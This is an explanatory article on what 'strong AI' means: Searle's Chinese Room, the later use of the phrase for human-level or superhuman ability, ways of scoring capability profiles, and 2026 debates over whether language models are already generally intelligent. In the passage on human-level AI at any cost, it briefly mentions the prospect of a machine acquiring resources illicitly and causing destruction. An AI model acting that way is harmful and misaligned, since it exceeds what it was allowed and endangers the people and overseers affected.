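# "Strong AI": human-level intelligence or intelligence beyond the human level

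## Where the phrase "strong AI" came from and what it has meant

"Strong AI", short for strong artificial intelligence, has three common meanings. The American philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to name the thesis that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Computer scientists, futurists and technology companies later used it for a level of ability, some meaning a machine about as intelligent as a human being and others a machine more intelligent than human beings.

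The sentence "strong AI will arrive by 2030" can therefore make any of these claims:

- In the mind sense, which is Searle's, some computer will by 2030 understand things and hold beliefs, as literally as people do, because of the program it runs.
- In the human-level sense, some machine will by 2030 have general intellectual ability about equal to a human being's.
- In the exceeding sense, some machine will by 2030 have general intellectual ability greater than that of human beings.

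General ability means being able to handle many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs only one kind of task, however well, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is still narrow.

The mind sense of "strong AI" is a poor fit for forecasts because it names a thesis, which, if true, is true already. A forecast could instead give a date for the first computer that has a mind because of its program. People who speak of strong AI "arriving" have usually switched from the thesis to a machine, often without noticing.

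### Searle's thesis and the Chinese Room

Searle distinguished two views of what computer simulations of human thought could teach psychologists and philosophers. According to weak (or "cautious") AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands and has other cognitive states. On this view, the program itself also explains human cognition, because it has cognitive states. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

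Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it comes burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any human reader will infer that he didn't. Schank's machine could do the same, using a stored representation of what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI, as Searle described them, held that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand such stories.

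The Chinese Room is Searle's argument against them. Imagine that Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room while people outside pass him batches of Chinese writing. They also give him rules in English for matching symbols purely by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, the symbols he returns answers, and the rules a program. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and scratch paper, and that the whole system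 understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, which would make him the whole system, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since, and many think it fails. Defenders of the systems reply, for instance, can say that a man who memorised the rules would have two minds, only one of which speaks Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to suppose there is a second mind is that the answers are correct. The outcome of this dispute hardly affects the meaning of "strong AI", because both sides are arguing about whether a program is enough for understanding, not about how capable a machine can become.

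Searle's examples show that strong AI, in his sense, did not require human-level ability. Schank's program handled simple stories, and Searle added that the same arguments applied to ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s. Neither came near general human ability, but either would have been a case of strong AI if it had understood what it processed. Searle also quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had written that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle took the remark as a warning about where strong AI leads, but it also shows how little skill a machine would need to qualify. The man in Searle's Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German even less, but he wrote that the computer's understanding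 was zero rather than partial.

Searle held that machines can think, though readers sometimes take him to have denied it. The abstract of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* says that only a machine could think, namely a brain or something with causal powers equivalent to a brain's. On this view, an artificial brain with those powers could think. Strong AI, according to the abstract, explains little about thinking because it is "not about machines but about programs". MIT course notes on a later restatement of the argument also distinguish a system's physical powers from the question of whether a program by itself amounts to thinking.

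Later reference works narrowed the thesis, though it remained a claim about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines strong AI as the claim that some artificial computation is thought, and computationalism as the claim that all thought is computation. Under this definition, strong AI could be true even if human minds worked on quite different principles, so it no longer includes Searle's second claim, about explaining human cognition.

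### Having a mind and being superhuman

Whether a machine has a mind and whether it surpasses human beings are separate questions, and so there are four possible combinations.

| | Has no mind | Has a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Not superhuman | Schank's story program, as Searle judged it; a machine that does everything a person can do and understands nothing | Schank's story program, as supporters of strong AI judged it; a machine that thinks about as well as a person and understands its own thoughts |
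| Superhuman | A machine that outperforms people across the board and understands nothing | A machine that outperforms people across the board and understands what it is doing |

The mind sense covers the whole right-hand column, provided the program is what gives the machine its mind. The exceeding sense covers the whole bottom row. The human-level sense covers only part of the top row, since Schank's program was far below the human level. It also covers the superhuman machines in the bottom row if "human-level" means "at least" the human level, but not if it means "approximately" the human level.

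Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a pain is the role it plays in relation to other mental states and the outside world. On this view, a machine whose states played all the right roles would have a mind, whatever it was made of. A functionalist might therefore expect a machine that thinks and acts as people do to be "strong AI" in the sense of having a mind, too. But this conclusion follows from a theory of mind rather than from the meaning of "human-level", and someone who rejects the theory can accept every measurement of the machine's ability and still deny that it understands anything.

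Writers about very capable machines have often deliberately left open the question of whether such machines would have minds. Superintelligence is usually defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), notes that his definition is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented". He grants that conscious experience might matter a great deal for some moral questions, but he focuses on what would cause superintelligence and what would follow from it. A superintelligence in his sense could belong in either box of the bottom row.

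### From a thesis about minds to a level of ability

Textbooks introduced computer science students to a modified version of Searle's distinction. The chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, in the second edition (2003) of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, presents two hypotheses. The weak AI hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent. The strong AI hypothesis is that machines which do so are "actually thinking (as opposed to simulating thinking)". This use of strong AI is close to Searle's, but the meaning of weak AI has changed. Searle used it for a view about method in psychology, with the computer as an instrument, while Russell and Norvig use it for a claim about what machines can do, which sets no upper limit on their abilities. A machine that surpassed every human at everything without actually thinking would confirm the weak hypothesis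 but provide no support for the strong one.

The same chapter gives modest examples of good performance without any claim to understanding. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which trained experts predicted outcomes such as a student's success or a criminal's chance of reoffending. In 19 of them, simple statistical methods predicted better than the experts. A program that graded essays for a business school admissions test agreed with human graders 97% of the time, about as often as two human graders agree with each other. *Philosophical Foundations* adds that such results do not mean computers use insight or understanding. The examples show that "weak" in "weak AI" did not refer to poor performance, but the tasks are too narrow to show that general ability would come without a mind.

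Russell and Norvig also reported that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one, so long as their programs work. They had some sympathy with this. They point out in *Philosophical Foundations* that most English speakers agree that aeroplanes fly and submarines do not swim, and that neither answer matters to aeronautical or naval engineers. On their account, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a conversational test for machines in 1950, took much the same attitude and thought the question "can machines think?" ill-defined. By contrast, the Open University course unit *Strong artificial intelligence* says that Turing and McCarthy certainly believed strong AI was possible, but that researchers today will rarely admit to believing it. Few people who build AI systems have found the phrase useful in its original sense.

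The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* used both labels in its section headings, "Weak AI: Can Machines Act Intelligently?" and "Strong AI: Can Machines Really Think?". The fourth edition (2020) dropped the labels, and the corresponding headings are "The Limits of AI" and "Can Machines Really Think?". *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety*, a set of lecture slides summarising the newer chapter, still defines strong AI as the claim that machines are thinking and not just acting as if they were. It then notes that the term later refers to "human-level" AI. The older sense partly remains, since the slides go on to describe consciousness as a theme in every debate on strong AI.

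By 2020 the change was well under way. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used the phrase for a level of machine intelligence in 2005. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), a paper that proposes a systems engineering approach to AI, uses both "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" for AI with capabilities similar to those of human intelligence, and "weak AI" for existing systems that solve specific problems. Course notes from 2019 at Simon Fraser University in Canada define strong AI as "a system that can do everything a human can do" and weak AI as a system that can do something as well as a human or better. Neither definition mentions thinking, and a superhuman chess program is weak AI under the second.

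No one seems to have announced the change in the phrase's meaning, so explaining it is partly guesswork. Engineers probably contributed, because they had inherited a striking phrase and had no interest in what it meant. The use of "weak AI" may also have played a part. Once people used "weak" for programs that do one job, "strong" was the obvious word for a program that could do all of them. *Topic and Method*, an introductory text on the philosophy of AI, describes a field in which "AI" has come to mean a collection of technical methods, while a minority wants to return to the classical ambitions of the discipline. That minority needed a name for its goal. It now usually says "artificial general intelligence", but "strong AI" had long been available.

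### How people use the phrase now

Reference works record the resulting confusion. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in the risks of AI. Its wiki calls strong AI "a multiply ambiguous expression", which can mean artificial general intelligence, human-level AI or superintelligence, "among other things". The wiki cites a general encyclopedia's page on the phrase for this sentence, so the two are not independent sources. The encyclopedia's page currently lists three meanings: artificial general intelligence, Searle's hypothesis and superintelligence. The wiki leaves Searle's meaning, which is about minds, to its "other things", a fair sign of how far the phrase's meaning had shifted among people who worry about capable machines.

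The neighbouring terms in these entries need a line each:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, and most writers add that it matches or surpasses human ability.
- Human-level AI, on the EA Forum wiki's definition, is AI at least as intelligent as the average or typical human, which is the "at least" reading.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from expert surveys for machines that can do human work, and its exact wording varies from survey to survey.

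The wiki's editors also identify a problem with the human-level sense. It could require a machine to match people in every capacity that makes up human intelligence, or only in the total of those capacities, so that great strength at mathematics might make up for poor judgement about people. Nobody has a settled way of weighing one capacity against another. A capability profile, which lists a system's level at each task separately, avoids adding capacities together but doesn't give a single answer to whether the system is "human-level".

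Researchers and teachers still use "strong AI" in the mind sense. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes strong AI, which seeks to realise mental states in computers, from weak AI, which only seeks to simulate minds. This is Searle's contrast, except that it treats strong AI as a project to carry out rather than a thesis to believe. Kauchak (2025), in *Philosophy and Ethics*, a lecture at Pomona College in California, presents the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that people can create machines that will actually think. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, part of a course from Aalto University in Finland, asks students to distinguish narrow from general AI and then to explain how that distinction differs from the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI. This seems the clearest way to arrange the terms, but the Simon Fraser notes arrange them differently.

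Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, write that AGI is "fundamentally different from Strong AI". They use AGI to mean broad cognitive capability, and strong AI to mean very powerful intelligence that also has real mental states, emotions and self-awareness, "in the sense of being conscious and sentient". Their definition of strong AI is stricter than Searle's, which never required the machine to be powerful. But their own description of AGI includes a degree of self-awareness, and they also call embodied sentience, the ability to have subjective experiences and feel sensations, essential for general intelligence. If they are right, nobody could build AGI without also building much of what they call strong AI. Whether general intelligence requires sentience is a substantive question about minds that should not be settled by definition.

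Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe a trap they call the illusion of consensus, in which a shared term gives the impression that people share a goal when they actually disagree about it. Their main target is "AGI", but they name "strong AI" among the related concepts that people disagree about in similar ways. They attribute much of the disagreement to values, because people who want different things from AI will define its goal differently. That explanation works better for the two ability senses than for the split between mind and ability. Two researchers may disagree about which human skills a machine ought to match because they care about different skills. But someone who uses "strong AI" for consciousness and someone who uses it for competence at office work are talking about different things rather than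 disagreeing about one goal.

IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021), an explainer for a general audience that was still online in 2026, combines the two meanings. It equates strong AI with AGI and requires such a machine to be as intelligent and as self-aware as a person. The machine must also be able to solve any kind of problem, which no human can do. The page uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and gives the voice assistant Siri as an example. It treats superintelligence as a further type that surpasses strong AI. IBM's strong AI therefore has to be conscious and human-level, and apparently no more than human-level, so it belongs only in the top right-hand box of the table. A machine that did all human work without being conscious would not qualify, though it would under the Simon Fraser definition. Under the heading "Tests of Strong AI", the page describes the Turing test and the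 Chinese Room, although Searle had offered the Chinese Room as a refutation of strong AI.

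## Strong AI as human-level intelligence

To test whether a machine is strong AI in the human-level sense, the tester first has to decide which human being sets the standard, which tasks count, and whether the machine must reach the standard at every task or only overall. The tester must also decide whether a machine far above the standard still qualifies. Two people who decide these things differently can agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

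### Which human, and which tasks

People's abilities vary so much that "as good as a human" is not a specific standard unless it says which human. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building superhuman AI, lists this variation as one of two core problems with the idea of human-level intelligence. In chess, for example, home computers of the 1980s could beat an average adult, but no computer won a match against the reigning world champion until 1997.

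The EA Forum's wiki uses the average or typical human as its standard, while other writers use a well-educated adult or a competent professional. Using the best human at each task is much more demanding, because nobody is the best at everything. A machine that matched the best mathematician at mathematics, the best translator at translation, and the best human at every other task would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived.

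In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's conversational test with an "employment test". To pass it, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample of jobs included receptionist, computer programmer, roofer's helper, paralegal, tour guide, small engine repairer, and marriage and family counsellor. It came from a list of more than 1,500, according to the slides for his 2008 Stanford lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

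Nilsson's employment test compares a machine with a whole workforce, since no single human can do every job. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests turning the test into a set of vocational exams, one for each economically important job. Its author doubted that anyone could pass a long list of them, though many unusually skilled people might if they had a lifetime to train for each. The test also requires a body, since dishwashers and roofers' helpers need one, while many other definitions cover only intellectual work. Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not any employer uses them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

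Some shorter tests ask a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, or to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Each treats success at a single demanding task as a sign of general ability, an inference that has misled people before. As MIRI recounts, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that the builders of a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Chess programs later beat all human players but could do nothing else. Nilsson's list is less prone to this mistake because no single narrow method would let a machine do 1,500 occupations.

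Even with a list of jobs, a definition of human-level AI needs a standard for how well machines must do them. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser while producing haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects and very cheap. If such machines fall short of the human level, machines might replace every worker without ever being human-level. If they qualify, it is hard to say how much worse the work may be. Buyers' preference can't be the standard, because buyers already prefer many things made by ordinary machines to the handmade versions. Customers' tastes can also make the standard too strict. If a few diners always insist on a human waiter, machines will never replace people in every job, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

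AI Impacts also distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. A machine that reproduces everything a person can do for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in the first sense, but employers would not use it to replace a worker. The expensive kind is enough to change how people react to AI, or to raise the question of whether a machine might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. Effects on wages and economic growth depend on the cheap kind. Katja Grace (2015), the group's founder, adds in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that the expensive kind could arrive years before the cheap one, although people often imagine the two arriving together. AI Impacts concluded that the gap would not necessarily be short, even though few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human worker, because an early system might also be much slower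 than a person.

### Comparing a machine's profile with a person's

Suppose that the human, the tasks and the price are settled, and that there are n abilities to compare. Let xᵢ be the machine's score at ability i and hᵢ the human score at the same ability. The full lists of scores, x and h, are the two capability profiles. "Human-level" can then mean any of these:

- **The machine matches people at every ability:** xᵢ ≥ hᵢ for every i.
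- **The machine matches people in total:** Σwᵢxᵢ ≥ Σwᵢhᵢ, where the weight wᵢ expresses how much ability i matters. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
- **The machine is close to people at every ability:** |xᵢ − hᵢ| ≤ m for every i, where m is some agreed margin.

The human level is a minimum if strong AI must match people, whether at every ability or in total (the "at least" reading), and a range if it only has to be close to them (the "approximately" reading).

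Suppose a hypothetical machine is tested on four abilities at which people score 100. It scores 300 at mathematics, 140 at factual knowledge, 110 at writing and 60 at learning on the job.

| What "human-level" requires | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching people at every ability | 60 is less than 100 | Fails |
| Matching people in total, equal weights | (300 + 140 + 110 + 60) ÷ 4 = 152.5 | Passes |
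| Matching people in total, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 | 30 + 14 + 11 + 42 = 97 | Fails |
| Being close to people at every ability, margin of 20 | 300 and 140 are too high, 60 is too low | Fails |

The machine is the same in the second and third rows. Someone who thinks learning on the job is most of what matters in a worker will call it subhuman, while someone who counts all four abilities equally will call it superhuman. If the other three abilities share the remaining weight equally, the verdict changes from superhuman to subhuman when learning on the job carries about 68% of the total. Nilsson's fraction of jobs also has implicit weights, because it counts geographers and retail salespeople as one job each, although far more people work in shops.

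A machine can pass under every choice of weights only if it matches people at every ability. If it falls short at even one, a critic can put nearly all the weight on that ability, and the total will fall short too. Comparing abilities one by one also requires only that someone can tell which of two performances is better, whereas a total requires units that can be added. A score of 300 for mathematics suggests something three times as good as a person, and it is unclear what that would mean. If no ability earned credit above 100, the machine's equal-weight average would drop from 152.5 to 90 and it would fail.

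Widening the margin does not fix the "approximately" reading in this example. The margin would have to be 200 to include the machine's mathematics score, and a machine that scored zero at everything would then also count as human-level.

Grace worries about the term mainly because of uneven profiles like this one. If a machine's skills develop at different rates, by the time the slowest reaches the human level, others will be far past it. Suppose the invented machine improves at learning on the job from 60 to 100 and at nothing else. It now at least matches people at every ability and scores three times the human level at mathematics. Grace writes that people would usually think of such a machine as extremely superhuman, though "human-level" suggests something that competes with people as an equal. AI Impacts likewise expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice.

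Under the "approximately" reading, a human-level machine may never exist, because its builders would have to bring every ability into the human range at the same time or deliberately hold some back, and they have no obvious commercial reason to do either. AI Impacts considers a looser standard, under which a human-level machine is competitive with a person but better at some things and worse at others. The group rejects this standard because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman. Its own standard requires a machine to match people at every skill, but the group warns that many predictions about human-level machines may come true before any machine technically meets that standard.

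### Scoring real systems

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure a profile like this for actual AI models. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and describes this as a definition of human-level AI. It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through a century of statistical work on ability tests. Physical skills don't count. The standard is one person rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people, but a full score requires mastery of everything tested, which most graduates could not show.

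| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for points missing elsewhere, and a machine reaches 100 only by scoring 10 on every ability. The definition therefore requires a machine to match people at every ability, while the percentage, an equally weighted total, tracks progress towards that. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model huge amounts of text to read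 again each time, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as expensive and unable to cope with weeks of accumulated experience.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get nine points for speed, and Reynolds asks whether something that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of this. They note that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The objection is stronger against quoting "57%" on its own than against the definition.

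*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) still combines the scores into a single number, but replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean, ((1/n)Σsᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where sᵢ is the score at ability i and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the weakest ability counts. The invented machine from the last section scores 152.5 at p = 1 and 110 at p = −1, both above the human score of 100, but only 97 at p = −2. As with the weights, a critic who wants the machine to fail can choose a value of p that makes it fail.

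Fourati's final score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published total. He cites ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, as partial support, because versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on it. But the two scales measure different things, and a rough match between their percentages is weak evidence that either measures generality. The 24% also depends partly on how he handles zeros. A single zero would make the result zero whenever p is zero or below, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and a larger replacement would have given GPT-5 a higher score. His argument that an average can hide a crippling gap is sound, but the exact figure is less reliable.

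Human tests are also difficult to apply to machines. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, points out that their designers wanted to tell people apart, and so assumed that every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A biology exam, for example, does not check whether candidates will remember taking it. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid much of this problem by testing memory, perception and speed directly, but a high mark on any one human test is still weaker evidence about a machine's abilities than about a person's.

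### Human-level, general and human-like

Most people who use the term AGI treat it as another name for human-level AI. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that this is a mistake. He imagines a technology company that invites you to try its new AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that its AI can't do these things because it is human-level, and most people can't do them either.

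The company is right under the "at least" reading. Humans score low on mental arithmetic, so a machine with an equally low score meets the standard, as does one that gives the answer (289,421) instantly. Under the "approximately" reading, the instant answer could disqualify the machine. Nobody would deliberately build the company's product, because arithmetic is the easiest ability to give a computer.

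Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything any other agent can learn. Machines can already learn things no unaided human can, such as estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He argues that humans are therefore not general, and that a truly general machine would surpass them. He concludes that human-level AI is at most equal to AGI, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence.

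He also borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut an infant's fibres and inserted a device that shuffled the signals in a fixed random order, the brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun is confident that it would never learn to see as well as a normal brain does. Human learning works on problems that evolution prepared people for but can fail on others that are no harder in principle.

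The premise about human limits is hard to dispute, but the conclusion that AGI equals superintelligence depends almost entirely on Yampolskiy's definition of "general". He uses the word to mean universal, whereas most writers on AGI use it to mean roughly as broad as a human being and treat people as the standard example of a general intelligence. LeCun starts from the same limits but concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy's argument does expose a bias in capability profiles. A list of abilities taken from human tests omits the tasks at which every person would score zero, so the comparison misses a machine's strengths at those tasks.

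In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) use "human-like" for a machine that thinks by processes comparable to people's, and "human-level" for one that thinks as well as people do. Neither implies the other, because a machine could equal people by methods very unlike human ones, and a faithful model of human thinking could perform poorly.

Recent experiments suggest that today's models are much less human-like than their test scores imply. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgements with people's judgements in published psychology experiments. Frontier models agree with people far less than people agree with one another, and they give confident, uniform answers where people give graded and varied ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from rival companies, tend to fail on the same experiments. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports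 a similar lack of variety. When researchers reword a question about values, people give the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so every time. This makes the models worse stand-ins for survey respondents, but being too consistent is not a reason to call a machine less than human-level.

### How the systems of 2026 compare

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, compared human abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to a slow flood. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By the end of 2026, the water had risen well above theorem proving. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution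 of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified it.

No one had solved the Riemann Hypothesis in 167 years. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) explains why this result does not justify a very high score for mathematics in the machine's profile. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, doubts that Claude could have done it alone. Because the two worked together, the result does not show what either would score without the other.

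Marcus also argues that the proof does not mean AGI has arrived, because AGI would not have needed the mathematician. This second step is less convincing. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, takes the well-educated adult as its standard, and such an adult could not prove the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of guidance. A machine that needed an expert's help with the proof could therefore fall below that standard only because of its other abilities.

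Tasks that most people find easy are a better test of human-level intelligence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between getting a task right at least once and getting it right reliably ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

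This is good evidence that the models' abilities are uneven, but weaker evidence that the best models fall below the human level. Random errors alone would explain part of the drop. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time, and people also make counting mistakes. A fair comparison would have people answer the same questions the same number of times, under the same rule. The choice of questions also makes the models look worse. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam consists of questions chosen because models had trouble with them, rather than a sample of everyday tasks.

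On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, social sense and trick wording, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The website used to state that they outperformed every model, the best of which, Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%. Its makers have since struck out that statement. Nine people are too few to establish the human level to within a couple of points, but people no longer have a clear lead even on questions chosen to favour them.

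Whether the best systems of late 2026 are human-level depends on the comparison. They are well above a well-educated adult in mathematics, and their breadth of knowledge exceeds any one person's, so they very probably match people in total on intellectual tasks if the scores are weighted equally and not capped. It is much more doubtful that they match people at every ability. Their visual perception is still unreliable, and although GPT-5's blank score for memory storage is a year old, overturning it would take a new measurement, not just a newer model. If human-level means close to people at every ability, neither far above nor far below, their mathematics alone rules it out. They also fail Nilsson's test, because its list of jobs includes "dishwasher", which they can't do without a robot.

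### The dispute over whether AI has already got there

Well before the Riemann proof, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, already have general intelligence of the human kind. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, made the argument in an invited Comment in *Nature* in early 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they begin by listing what general intelligence does not require. It does not have to be perfect or cover every task, since no person meets either standard. It also does not have to work like a human brain or exceed human intelligence. It does not need a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody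 thought him less intelligent for it.

Chen and colleagues then set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Johnson reports that the four scholars judged the best models to have met the conversational and expert tiers. They did not consider the superhuman tier necessary, because few people have ever reached it. Models have at least a partial claim to that tier because of the Riemann proof, subject to Marcus's point about who directed the work.

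The case depends on comparing models with individual humans. Chen told Johnson that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This is a fair reply to critics who fault a model for failing at something most people also fail at, but it is less effective against those who point to an ability that nearly everyone has and the model lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare models with an individual human, yet they reached the opposite verdict on GPT-5 a few months earlier because they require the machine to match the person at every ability. Chen and colleagues ask for strong performance across many domains and allow gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several ways of defining AGI, gives much the same explanation. The systems tested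 in 2025 do not meet the standard of a well-educated adult, because they would have to match that adult across the full range of abilities and their own abilities are uneven.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply also published in *Nature*, objects to the whole method. Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, although only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they understand anything. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

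It is hard to see how any machine could meet Vannacci's condition, since a program's behaviour always follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists explained human thought completely in terms of neurons, few people would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also leaves much unexplained, and Bergen, one of the four scholars, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Mostly, though, Vannacci and Chen's group are answering different questions. Vannacci asks whether there is understanding behind the performance, which is close to Searle's question about programs and minds. A machine could fail Vannacci's condition and still match people at every ability on the list.

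In an updated version of their paper that responds to the Comment, Subasioglu and Subasioglu raise a more practical difficulty. A series of tests can establish general intelligence only if each test measures what it is meant to measure, and they doubt that these do. ARC-AGI-2 was designed so that memorisation would not help, and systems that had mastered its predecessor scored in the low single digits on it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also distinguish between the capacity to learn and exposure to the material. An adult can be intelligent and know nothing about a subject they have never encountered. By the same reasoning, a model's high score may show only that similar questions were in its training data. Outsiders can't check this because the companies do not publish that data.

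The objection is strong against exam results, including many of the olympiad and doctoral-level problems in the expert tier. It is much weaker against the Riemann hypothesis, because no proof existed for a model to memorise. But one new proof in one field doesn't show how well the same system would learn an unfamiliar job. Reynolds, Fourati and Hendrycks's group all found that the models of 2025 were weakest at this kind of learning.

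## Strong AI as intelligence beyond the human level

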